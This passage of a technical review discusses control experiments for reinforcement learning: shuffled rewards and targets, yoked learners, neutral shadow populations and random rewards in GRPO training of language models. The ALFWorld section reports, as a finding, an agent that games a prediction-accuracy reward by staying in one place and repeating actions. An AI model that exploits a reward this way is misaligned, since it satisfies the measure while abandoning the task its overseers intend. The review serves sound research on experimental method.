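In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues shuffled text instead of rewards. PertMind wrote a short biological brief for each of 36 genetic screens, and another language model used the brief to rank the genes most likely to matter. Giving the ranking model a brief written for a different screen did not reproduce the gain from the matched brief, and neither did giving it text that copied only the format. A generic note gave a smaller gain. The ranking therefore depended on the brief's content, but the experiment does not show which part of PertMind's training produced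 that content.

### Permuted targets in an auxiliary loss

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by contrast, permuted text worked as well as true text. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it in the right place. The agent was a four-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO on a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also wrote a short prediction of what it would observe next, including its location and whether it would see any objects.

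The shuffled signal in this experiment is an auxiliary loss and not a reward. After each ordinary update, the training program gives the model a target text y for its situation x and raises the probability of that text directly, by lowering

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \beta = 0.1 .$$

The model doesn't have to produce y first, and no advantage determines whether y becomes more or less probable. In the true version, y correctly describes the next observation. The task reward is the same in every version.

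The table gives the percentage of games won. The training figures are averages over the last six validation rounds of 32 games each. The final test uses 140 games and the same random seed (0) as the first column of results.

| Version | Extra training | Training, seed 0 | Training, mean of three seeds | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 49.5 | 46.7 | 42.9 |
| Compute replay | Twice as many passes over the data, no target text | 48.9 | – | 48.6 |
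| Random tokens | Random words without the prediction format | 61.5 | – | 67.9 |
| Random vocabulary | Unrelated words in the prediction format | 73.4 | 70.6 | 87.1 |
| Shuffled targets | True predictions from other steps | 76.0 | 61.8 | 81.4 |
| True targets | The correct prediction for each step | 69.3 | 60.9 | 68.6 |

Each row adds one feature. Random words without any format raise the score by 12 points during training, and putting unrelated words into the prediction format adds another 12. The shuffled targets then add the game's vocabulary and descriptions of situations that really occur, and the true targets add a match to the step. Neither of these last two additions brings a reliable gain.

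The row with unrelated words is necessary because a shuffled prediction can be right by accident. Many steps share a location, and the question of whether any object is visible has only two possible answers. If shuffled targets were often partly correct, they could do as well as true ones even if correctness mattered. Unrelated words are never correct, and they did at least as well.

This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three seeds. The true targets scored 6.7 points below the shuffled ones with one seed, and 3.1 and 1.1 points above them with the other two. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −14 to +12 points, so correct pairing could still have a moderate benefit. The true targets scored lower than unrelated words with all three seeds, by an average of 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −22 to +3.

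These results rule out extra computing as the cause of the improvement. They also make it very unlikely that the agent improved by learning to predict its surroundings, as a reader who saw only the baseline and the true targets would naturally conclude. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* attributes the gain to regularisation from the additional update. The controls are better evidence that the gain did not come from prediction than that it came from regularisation, because none of them shows how text about nothing in particular makes an agent better at household tasks.

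There is a mathematical reason why shuffled targets can move a model consistently when shuffled rewards cannot. For a situation x, the average update under a random permutation of N targets points along

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x),$$

which is generally not zero, unlike the average update from shuffled rewards. It pushes the model to produce each target text as often as that text occurs in the whole collection, whatever the situation. The format and the common words appear in nearly every target, so the model learns them even though every pairing is random.

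Another control tested whether the auxiliary update needs a consistent direction. It kept the update's structure and weight but gave it a random sign for each token, so that the updates averaged to zero. This version scored 43.2%, within the range of the three baseline runs. Random disturbance of the model's weights therefore does not explain the gain.

The content of the targets made more difference in a larger model, with eight billion parameters. Two of the three runs with true targets ended at zero success, and the third reached 72.4%. One run with shuffled targets reached 78.6%, and one with true targets at half the weight reached 65.1%. True targets might carry a risk at this size that shuffled ones do not, but one shuffled run is too few to tell. Even if shuffled targets also failed in two runs out of three, a single run would succeed a third of the time.

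The same paper also used the prediction signal as a reward, and there its content mattered a great deal. The agent earned a small reward whenever its predictions became more accurate from one step to the next. A random-reward control replaced the accuracy scores with random numbers that had the same variance at each step. The agent won 49.5% of games without the extra reward, 23.4% with the random one and 1.0% with the true one. Adding the random reward therefore lowered the win rate by 26.1 percentage points (the presence effect), and replacing it with the true reward lowered it by another 22.4 (the structure effect).

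The true reward did more damage because the agent could exploit it. An agent that stays in one place and repeats itself can predict its next observation perfectly. In replays, a smaller model that had collapsed in this way visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one. No behaviour earns more of a random reward, so the random version disrupted learning without leading the agent to collapse this way. PertMind's pathway reward is safer in this respect, since the model's answer cannot change what the drug did to the cell.

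### Scores that select and scores that a model reads

In program search guided by a language model, a score can influence the result in two ways. The search algorithm uses it to decide which programs to keep, and the prompt may also include it when the model writes the next program. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm uses the score only for selection, because its mutations are random. A language model can read that one program scored 0.9 and another 0.2, and imitate the better one. An experimenter can shuffle the scores used for selection separately from those shown in the prompt.

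| | Prompt shows true scores | Prompt shows shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection uses true scores** | Ordinary search | Good programs survive, but the numbers beside them are wrong |
| **Selection uses shuffled scores** | Programs survive by chance, but the model can see which survivors are good | Neither selection nor the displayed numbers carry information about quality |

If only the displayed scores are wrong, any loss of performance shows how much the model relied on them. There may be no loss, because the prompt still contains programs selected by their true scores, and the model can judge the code for itself. If only selection is random, the search can no longer preferentially keep good programs, but the model can partly compensate by copying whichever program in the prompt has the highest score. To remove the score's influence completely, the experimenter must use the same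 permuted values for both display and selection.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, came close to separating these uses. They ran 1,750 searches for better prompts and short Python functions, varying inheritance and feedback. In some runs each proposal edited the best version so far, and in others it always edited the original. Feedback ranged from nothing to a summary of every failure. Prompt searches were limited to eight evaluations and code searches to twelve, including the evaluation of the original. The table gives accuracy on held-out cases, averaged over seven tasks with ten runs each.

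| | No feedback | Score and first four failures | Summary of all failures with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit the original each time** | 0.515 | 0.633 | 0.789 |
| **Edit the best version so far** | – | 0.946 | 0.928 |

Inheritance made a larger difference than the amount of feedback. A model that built on the best version but saw only four failures scored 0.157 higher than one that started again each time but saw a summary of all failures. Across the four kinds of feedback in the main experiment, inheritance added 0.238 on average (95% interval 0.224 to 0.252). With a second language model and five of the tasks, it added 0.222.

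Hiding a score is different from shuffling it. In the runs without feedback, the model saw neither scores nor failures, but the search still used the true scores to choose the best proposal at the end. The accuracy of 0.515 therefore includes the benefit of selecting among several attempts by their true scores. No run edited the best program so far without feedback (the empty cell in the table), so the results don't show how much a model gains from feedback when selection already supplies good parents.

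The effect of inheritance also has two possible sources, because proposals can build on earlier edits and the search uses true scores to choose which edits to build on. A run with shuffled selection would still accumulate edits, but it would choose among them without using their true scores. If it did nearly as well as ordinary search, most of the 0.238 would come from revising over more than one step. If it did no better than starting again each time, the benefit would depend on choosing parents by their true scores.

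Sometimes the model can improve on the original prompt without a score. In a task about date formats, the original prompt was right in 75% of cases, and the runs without feedback reached 100%. When the task was to write code that reads durations, showing the model four failures lowered accuracy from 0.633 to 0.562 if each proposal started from the original. The model wrote code for the formats it was shown and dropped others it would otherwise have handled. A shuffled search may therefore do well because the language model can already solve the task without feedback, or badly because misleading feedback steers it away from solutions it would otherwise have produced.

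Feedback contains text as well as scores. In a task with bank customers' questions, the model had to discover the names of twelve categories, which appeared only in the descriptions of failures. Building on the best version of the prompt gave an accuracy of 0.372. When Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the model to copy such facts into the prompt, accuracy rose to 0.856, and the final prompts contained an average of 11.7 of the twelve names. Permuting only the scores in this task would leave the names visible. A semantic shuffle would have to swap whole feedback messages between candidates, and even a message from the wrong candidate would contain correct category names.

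Yang and Shi cite their own audit (Yang and Shi, 2026) of 27 recommendation and ranking systems that improve their own code or settings. They report that none had a baseline that spent the same budget on random search or on repeated edits of the original. Without such a baseline, a reader cannot tell how much of a reported gain came from having many attempts. The baseline is more urgent than a shuffle because it shows whether feedback and selection produced any gain to explain.

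In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used a language model to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. They compared evolutionary search with independent prompting, which produced the same number of programs and kept the best. The independent prompts didn't include earlier programs or their scores. On a scale where 0% is a simple fixed rule and 100% is a reference program given the true state of the radio channel, independent prompting reached 16.3% on new data. Evolution reached 32.1% from scratch and 51.0% from a supplied starting program.

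Repeated prompting thus achieves about half of the result of evolution from scratch. The other 15.8 points reflect the combined effect of the inherited code, the selection of parents by true score and the information in the prompt. The prompt included the parent's score and a summary of its behaviour, such as how often it missed its targets. If only the displayed score were shuffled, the model could still infer from the summary whether the parent was any good.

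Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, changed the model instead of the scores. Their search keeps the best fifth of the candidates, selects parents from that group in proportion to fitness and puts those parents in the prompt. Across 15 models and eight tasks, a model's best result without any search correlated with its final result, although models that started out equal often ended far apart. The researchers then had a model that was worse at improving on parent candidates write some of the new ones. As that model wrote a larger share, results fell steadily in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt writing. This shows that the quality of the proposals matters when selection works properly, but not how much the proposals depend on true scores.

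A direct test would run all four combinations in the table of true and shuffled scores, with the same budget for each, and add a fifth run of independent prompting. Each program should keep its false score for the whole run, because a model given the same code with a new number in every prompt might learn to ignore the numbers. The order of programs in the prompt can also reveal their true ranking. OPRO, an earlier method that Yang and Shi describe, lists past instructions in order of score, so changing the numbers without changing the order would leave the true ranking visible. The final program, like a checkpoint, should be chosen carefully and by the same rule in every run.

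### What a partial shuffle can establish

In both the PertMind and ALFWorld experiments, the researchers kept the true task reward and shuffled an added signal. PertMind's pathway labels had to be correct to help a model that was already learning from correct gene labels. The ALFWorld agent, which was learning from real successes and failures, did not need correct predictions to benefit from extra text. Neither experiment tests whether the task reward itself had to be correct.

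The shuffled signals entered training differently, so the opposite results do not show that content matters in biology but not in games. PertMind's permuted labels changed the reward for the whole response containing the gene answer, so they could make a response with bad biological reasoning more probable. The auxiliary loss was applied to the prediction text in a separate update. The researcher measured how much this update changed the probabilities of the agent's ordinary responses, and the change stayed at zero. Wrong text could therefore do little harm, while its format and the update itself could still help.

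A partial shuffle also needs a baseline run without the added signal. If Wu and colleagues had compared only the true and shuffled pathway labels, the gap could have come entirely from the harm done by wrong labels, with true labels adding nothing. The full version also beat the prompt-only version, which rules this out. In ALFWorld, runs with true and shuffled targets both scored about 15 points above the baseline on average over three seeds. Without that baseline, their similar results would have made the signal look as if it had no effect.

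When shuffling one part of a reward changes nothing, the unshuffled parts may carry the same information as the shuffled one. If correct gene labels already taught a model everything that pathway labels could, permuting the pathway labels might make no difference, even though the pathway labels alone would have been enough to train it. The experimenter can check by shuffling each part separately and then both together. For PertMind, that would mean adding one run with permuted gene labels and true pathway labels, and another with both permuted. Only the run with both permuted would show how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning remains when no part of the reward refers to the right experiment.

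## Copying the rewards of a real run: yoked learners and neutral populations

A control run that shuffles its own rewards seldom improves, so its rewards don't rise as they do in a successful run. A yoked control instead copies the timing and trend of the rewards in a real run. One learner (the leader) earns rewards in the ordinary way, and another (the follower) receives rewards at the same moments, whatever it does.

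The design comes from research on animal learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* recounts its best-known use, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's 1967 experiment on learned helplessness. Pairs of dogs in harnesses received electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock for both dogs by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog, called the yoked dog, had a panel that did nothing. Both dogs therefore received the same number of shocks of the same length. A day later, each dog could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs whose panel had worked learned this as readily as dogs with no earlier shocks, while most of the yoked dogs never did.

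The dogs with no earlier shocks correspond to the run without a reward signal. The dogs with control showed no overall gain over them, because a negative presence effect and a positive structure effect of about the same size cancelled out. Seligman and Maier first concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they revised this account, arguing that passivity is the default response to shocks an animal cannot control and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

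For a language model that learns by policy gradient, the follower's i-th answer to a prompt receives the reward of the leader's i-th answer to the same prompt. If the two models sample their answers independently, the follower's average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i^{\text{leader}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i^{\text{leader}}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\big] = 0,$$

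because the last average is zero for any model that samples its own answers. Shuffling uncentred rewards within a group leaves a fraction of the true gradient, but yoking leaves none. The two runs must use different random seeds, however. Identical copies with the same seed would write the same answers at first, and the follower would then receive the correct rewards.

### Church's objection

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that random differences between partners can produce a systematic difference between leaders and followers. In an invented example, food teaches animals nothing but excites half of them. The excitable animals press a lever on every trial that follows one with food, and the calm ones never press. Each animal gets one free piece of food at the start. After that, a leader gets food whenever it presses, and a follower gets food whenever its leader does. Random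 pairing makes the four combinations of excitable and calm partners equally likely. The table shows how often each animal presses, ignoring the first trial.

| Leader | Follower | Leader presses | Follower presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | Excitable | 100% | 100% |
| Excitable | Calm | 100% | 0% |
| Calm | Excitable | 0% | 0% |
| Calm | Calm | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **25%** |

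Leaders press twice as often as followers because every excitable leader produces the food that keeps it pressing, while half of the excitable followers have a calm leader and get none. An experimenter would conclude that control over the food matters, although no animal has learned anything about the lever, and testing more pairs would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

Two remedies work in this example. If the experimenter tests the animals first and pairs similar ones, both averages are 50%. Self-yoking, in which an animal later receives its own earlier record of food regardless of what it does, also gives 50%, although by then the animal has been through a whole session. Giving each leader several followers leaves the followers at 25%. So does reciprocal yoking, in which each animal leads in one session and follows in another, because an excitable animal with a calm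 partner still presses only when it leads. Matching covers only what the first test measures. An animal's excitability may also vary from minute to minute, in which case food arrives when the leader is excitable and not necessarily when the follower is.

Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, examined how much this bias matters in practice. In these experiments, a leader can prevent a puff of air to the eye by blinking in time, and its follower gets the puff whenever the leader does. Leaders usually end up blinking more than followers. Cormier ran three experiments on a total of 228 rabbits, using matching before yoking, multiple yoking, reciprocal yoking and self-yoking. He concluded that the usual difference between leaders and followers was the result of bias, and suggested that the same might be true in other research programmes. The result concerns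 one reflex in one species, but it shows that the bias can be large enough to produce the entire difference between leaders and followers.

### Yoked copies of a language model

With software, the leader and the follower can start as exact copies. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* uses this to test whether control over rewards affects a model's plasticity, meaning how fast it later learns something else. The main model, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a text game where it chose A or B twice. Each copy then trained for 64 updates of eight plays each. The contingent copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after "B, then A" and 0.1 after any other sequence. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

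Both copies also lost 0.2 for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. For the contingent copy, "B, then A" still earned 0.7 on average, and no other answer earned more than 0.1. The yoked copy's answers affected only this penalty, so it did best by starting with A. Over eight pairs, the contingent copies answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies answered "A, then A" 2,369 times and the contingent copies 23 times.

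The experimenter then kept only each copy's weights and trained it on a new version of the game with different answer symbols. Separate runs rewarded each of the four possible sequences. A copy's gain was its average score at six points between the first and the 32nd update, minus its score at the start. Contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is a hundredth of a unit of expected reward. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both kinds of copy ended up equally good, so control changed only the speed of learning.

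The contingent copies' advantage lay mainly in how the weights responded to training. They had more to gain on the two sequences that repeat one answer, because they started behind their twins there, but they overtook them within four updates, which a low start alone would not explain. The experimenter also simulated the later training with a linear approximation of each copy. When the simulated twins kept their own starting answers but responded identically to each training step, the predicted advantage almost vanished, at between −1.44 and 0.38 points.

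The experimenter added reference copies to test whether having control helped the contingent copies or lacking it harmed the yoked ones. Every copy in the study also practised a second game by ordinary supervised training, and the reference copies did only that. Over eight new starting models, contingent copies gained 3.24 points more than yoked copies (the structure effect), and yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than reference copies (the presence effect, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50). Unlike the yoked dogs, the yoked copies did about as well as copies that never had the experience. However, the presence effect combines the effects of uninformative rewards and an informative cost. If learning to avoid the cost helped the yoked copies later, that benefit could hide some harm from the rewards.

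The copies had also practised different answers. To measure what practice contributed, the experimenter trained more copies by supervision on the contingent copies' answers, without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, and the contingent copies gained 3.81 more. Practice could therefore account for most of the benefit. Starting from identical copies only partly answers Church's objection. It removes differences between partners at the start, but their weights diverge after the first updates, and from then on only the leader's behaviour determines the rewards.

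Experiment 2 removes these problems by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies of a pair trained on the same written answers in the same order, with no cost. In each group of eight plays, two had the answer "B, then A". The contingent copy was rewarded on those two plays, and its twin on two drawn at random from the eight. The twin therefore received a redrawn shuffle, as in the earlier example of eight responses with two correct. The rewards came from a schedule drawn up before training, so neither copy was a leader and Church's objection does not apply.

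The contingent copies learned faster again in Experiment 2, where the task had three options and required three answers in a row. Over the first eight updates, their probability of producing a correct sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more than that of their yoked twins (7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. This figure isn't comparable with the 4.02 points from the first experiment, which used a different task, score and period. The contingent copies also started 2.92 points ahead. The gain excludes that lead, but probability may rise faster from a higher start, and the experimenter ran no simulation to rule this out here. Experiment 2 also had no reference copies, so the difference could combine a benefit for one twin with harm to the other.

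It is also unclear whether "control" is the right name for the cause. The contingent copy's updates all pushed towards the same answer, whereas its twin's updates pushed in random directions and cancelled on average. The paper leaves open whether consistent updates would be enough without rewards that depend on the answers. The first experiment suggests they might be, because its supervised copies had consistent updates and no rewards. In this kind of learner, rewards can affect the weights only through the size and direction of the updates, so the two explanations may be hard to separate. The paper proposes a test in real post-training: assign rewards at random for some share of the prompts and see whether later learning slows as that share increases.

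### Exchanging whole reward histories

An experimenter can also yoke learners after the fact by exchanging the rewards in their records, as Xie did with simulated gamblers. In this donor-sequence permutation, a model must predict a gambler's next choice among four slot machines from that gambler's own past choices and another gambler's rewards. The other gambler is called the donor.

Because Xie wrote the program that generated the choices, the program's response to false rewards provides a standard for judging other models. That response depends heavily on the kind of false reward. In a validation set where only rewards drove the choices, donor rewards raised the program's prediction error by 2.060 nats per choice, while a constant reward of 50 raised it by 1.043.

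The program's rules explain the gap. It estimates a value for each machine, starting at 50, and gives the machine with the highest value a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. If every reward is 50, the four values stay tied and each machine gets a probability of 1/4. The error is then ln 4, or 1.386 nats, compared with about 0.34 for the true rewards. Donor rewards make the program favour the wrong machine, and whenever the gambler chose a different one, the error is −ln 0.025, or about 3.69 nats. Donor rewards therefore produce larger errors than a constant reward if a learner strongly favours the machine it rates highest, because they mislead it rather than leave it uninformed.

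Even the effect of a constant reward depends on the constant chosen. These gamblers earned about 61 on average. A constant reward of 61 would pull a machine's value further above 50 the more often the gambler had chosen it, so the program would favour familiar machines instead of treating all four alike. Which edit raises error more also depends on the model. Deleting the rewards raised one Transformer's error by 0.220 nats and donor rewards raised it by 0.094, while the figures for a fine-tuned Llama model were 0.152 and 0.206. A paper that reports the effect of removing reward information therefore has to specify what replaced that information.

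Xie's exchange differs from live yoking because the recorded choices stay fixed. A gambler who had received the donor's rewards would have chosen differently from the second trial on. The exchange therefore measures how much a prediction depends on the recorded rewards, but not how receiving someone else's rewards would have changed the gamblers.

### Neutral shadows of evolving populations

Some evolving populations have no reward to shuffle. In Echo, a simulated ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland, agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate, and an agent copies itself once it has enough resources. Nobody assigns the agents fitness scores. An experimenter can still copy the consequences of success, namely births and deaths, and assign them to agents at random. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) built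 such "neutral analogues" for two simpler simulations. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) did the same for Echo and called the result a neutral shadow.

1. Run Echo and, alongside it, keep a shadow population whose members have a genotype (a label for their hereditary make-up) but no resources, no location and no dealings with each other.
2. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, pick a shadow member at random to be a parent. Its child inherits the genotype unless a mutation, at the same rate as in Echo, gives it a new one.
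3. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, remove a random member of the shadow.
4. In both populations, give each genotype a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the genotype exists. The average counter over all living genotypes is the mean evolutionary activity.
5. Subtract the shadow's activity from Echo's and credit the excess to adaptation.

The shadow is a yoked follower in which a whole population takes the place of the second animal. Its genotypes spread and die out by drift alone, but the number and timing of births and deaths match the real run. Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, express the excess as a fraction of the neutral level:

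$$\bar A_{\text{excess}} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{observed}} - \bar A_{\text{neutral}}}{\bar A_{\text{neutral}}} .$$

If genotypes in the real run have ten times the activity of those in the shadow, the excess is 9.

Echo with almost no mutation shows why the subtraction is necessary. The population consists of a single genotype nearly all the time, and its counter climbs by one per step without end. The shadow's counter climbs at the same rate, so the excess is zero, but without this control the climb would look like ever-growing evolutionary success. At moderate mutation rates, Bedau and colleagues found a clear excess when agents interacted often and the metabolic tax was high, and practically none when both settings were very low. Where there was an excess, Echo also had fewer genotypes than its shadow, because selection keeps removing poorly adapted ones. Random selection would therefore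 score higher if the outcome were the number of genotypes.

An experimenter cannot use anything the shadow copies from the real run as an outcome measure. In one of the 1997 simulations, agents feed on small patches of resources, and population size is a good measure of how well the genotypes are adapted. The neutral analogue copies the births and deaths, so its population size is the same at every step, and comparing the two sizes does not reveal this result of adaptation. Similarly, an experimenter cannot use the rewards to compare a yoked learner with its leader.

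The excess may also include effects that few people would call adaptation. Rechtsteiner and Bedau studied agents that live on a thin strip of resources, with a shadow population that had no space. At mutation rates near one, the excess rose sharply because nearly every child lost the ability to stay on the strip. The founders therefore faced little competition and lived much longer, whatever their other traits. Rechtsteiner and Bedau count this as an adaptive advantage of the founders, but it is at least as much a result of arriving first. They also caution that excess activity measures how long genotypes persist because of adaptation, not how well adapted they are. The experimenter also has to choose in advance what carries a counter, such as a gene or a whole genotype, and the counters may miss new kinds of unit that evolve later.

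A more basic problem is that the shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to match. Channon raised this in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, after his own simulation, Geb, had passed the test for unbounded evolution that Bedau and colleagues proposed. After millions of steps, the real population consists of closely related, well-adapted agents, while the shadow is scattered over unrelated genotypes. The shadow therefore doesn't show what random selection would do to the real population. Channon also objected to using the mean, because a single component that survives forever can make it grow without limit. The median grew in Geb, but it also grew in the shadow, so the old method was inconclusive.

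Channon's remedy is to reset the shadow to an exact copy of the real population every thousand time steps, with random selection acting on it between resets. Each component gains a point if it survives the interval only in the real run, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. With this correction, Channon still found that Geb's evolution was open-ended.

The same idea would work for learners that receive rewards. An experimenter could copy the real model every few hundred updates, train the copy briefly on a partner's rewards, and compare it with the real model. This would show what the content of the reward contributes at each stage of training, but not where a learner that never received informative rewards would end up.

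### Random selection in Picbreeder

The Picbreeder replication by Earle and colleagues includes two kinds of random selection, which remove different amounts of its vision-language model's influence. In each session, the model starts either from a picture it picks from the shared archive, which the paper calls branching, or from random pictures. It then chooses parents through 20 generations of 15 pictures each and publishes one result. Separate copies of the model rate published pictures. In the fully random baseline, all branching, selection and publication decisions are random. In another series, choices within sessions are random with probability ε, but the model still handles branching and rating, even at ε = 1.

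| Condition | Coverage of nouns | Visual variety | Balance of the family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.540 |
| Random choices within sessions (ε = 1) | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.275 |
| A quarter of the choices random (ε = 0.25) | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.249 |
| Model makes all choices (ε = 0) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.363 |

Most of the model's gain in recognisable content comes from its choices within sessions, which raise the coverage of nouns from 0.082 to 0.087. Branching and rating add only 0.002 to the fully random score. Earle and colleagues cite this smaller gain and a few recognisable pictures as evidence that the model can slowly steer evolution through branching and rating alone. But with six runs per condition and standard errors of about 0.001, the 0.002 gain could easily be chance. The random actions also sometimes switched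 colour on or off or changed the strength of mutation, so the series with ε varies these settings as well as the choice of parents.

When a quarter of the choices were random, the archive was more varied than when none were, and it covered the nouns at least as well. Without randomness, the model tended to fill the archive with dozens of near-copies of the same form. Comparing the fully guided run with a purely random baseline would not have revealed this, because the two score about the same on visual variety.

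Neither random condition is a neutral shadow. The last column of the table, where a higher value means that lineages branch more evenly, shows why this matters. The guided runs return repeatedly to a few favourite pictures, while the fully random runs spread their sessions widely. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of having favourites with the effect of which pictures become favourites. Ratings complicate the comparison further because they also influence which pictures the model sees when it branches, much as displayed scores can guide a model in program search.

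A shadow could separate the two effects by copying a guided run's branching pattern. Whenever the guided run started from a picture for the first time, the shadow would pick one of its own unused pictures at random, then return to it as often as the guided run returned to the original. All choices within sessions would be random. The shadow would then also reuse some pictures more than others, but these would be arbitrary, so any remaining advantage of the guided run would have to come from the model basing its choices on the pictures' content.

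## Language models that improve under random rewards

In several of the experiments so far, an uninformative reward left the learner near its starting point or made it worse, but some language models improve a great deal under such rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. It gained 29.1 percentage points after 300 steps with correct rewards, and still gained 21.4 percentage points when a coin flip decided every reward.

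| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | it is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The presence effect of the random reward is 21.4 points and the structure effect is 7.7, so nearly three quarters of the gain did not depend on which answers were right. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse, although correct rewards improved several of them.

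### Coin flips and shuffles

A coin-flip reward is a random-reward control that, unlike a shuffle, can change how many answers are rewarded. If 2 of a prompt's 16 answers are correct, shuffling within the group still gives two answers a reward of 1, while coin flips reward eight on average. Under coin flips, all 16 rewards are identical in only about one group in 33,000, so the model also trains on prompts that it always or never solves.

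Coin-flip rewards have the advantage of carrying no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is independent of the prompt, the answer and everything earlier in training, replacing the answer checker with any other does not change the probability of any training run. Rewards shuffled within groups lack this property, because the number of rewards equal to 1 in each group still depends on the checker.

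The exact probability of a random reward seems to matter little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups contain any reward, so on average about one of the 64 prompts in a batch produces an update. A shuffled reward would probably have helped this model too.

### How clipping can favour existing habits

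Random advantages produce an average update of zero, as the earlier proof showed, but that proof leaves out clipping. GRPO often takes several updates from one batch of answers. Shao and colleagues took eight, each from 128 of 1,024 answers. After the first update, the model has changed, so a token (a word or part of one) may be more or less probable than when the model wrote it. Let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. For a token in an answer with advantage A, the clipped objective is

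$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2,$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the gradient is A∇ρ until ρ reaches 1.2, and zero beyond that. If A is negative, the gradient is A∇ρ until ρ falls to 0.8, and zero below that.

Under random rewards, A is unrelated to the token, and its positive and negative values balance. Let μ be the average of A when every negative value counts as zero, which is about 0.48 for groups of 16. The average gradient is then

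$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gradient}] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon, \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

Below the clipping range, only positive advantages still affect a token's probability, and they raise it. Above the range, only negative advantages affect it, and they lower it. Clipping therefore pulls probabilities back towards their old values.

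This pull is lopsided because no probability can exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024 and can leave it at either end. A token at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02 and can leave it only at the bottom, so clipping can push its probability up but never down. The same is true of every token above 0.83. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model therefore concentrates on what it already tends to do.

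One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues rewarded the model only for including the word "python".

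The same bias would not help a model whose usual approach is no more accurate than its alternatives. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its answers and gets 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. The Llama models that Shao and colleagues examined either wrote no code or gained nothing from it.

Shao and colleagues tested the conjecture by removing clipping. With clipping, random rewards increased both the use of code and accuracy, but without it they produced no reliable improvement. However, two of the three versions without clipping used only one update per batch instead of eight, which gave the model less opportunity to change. The third version switched clipping off but kept all eight updates, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

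Chen and colleagues argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter. They repeated the training with similar settings and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. From this figure and other settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

The correction could still matter despite that ratio, because it may keep pushing the model in the same direction, while the unclipped part only makes the model drift randomly. This drift grows with the square root of the number of updates. If the ratio also holds for the updates, a consistent push one seventeenth as large would catch up with the drift after about 17², or roughly 290, updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates.

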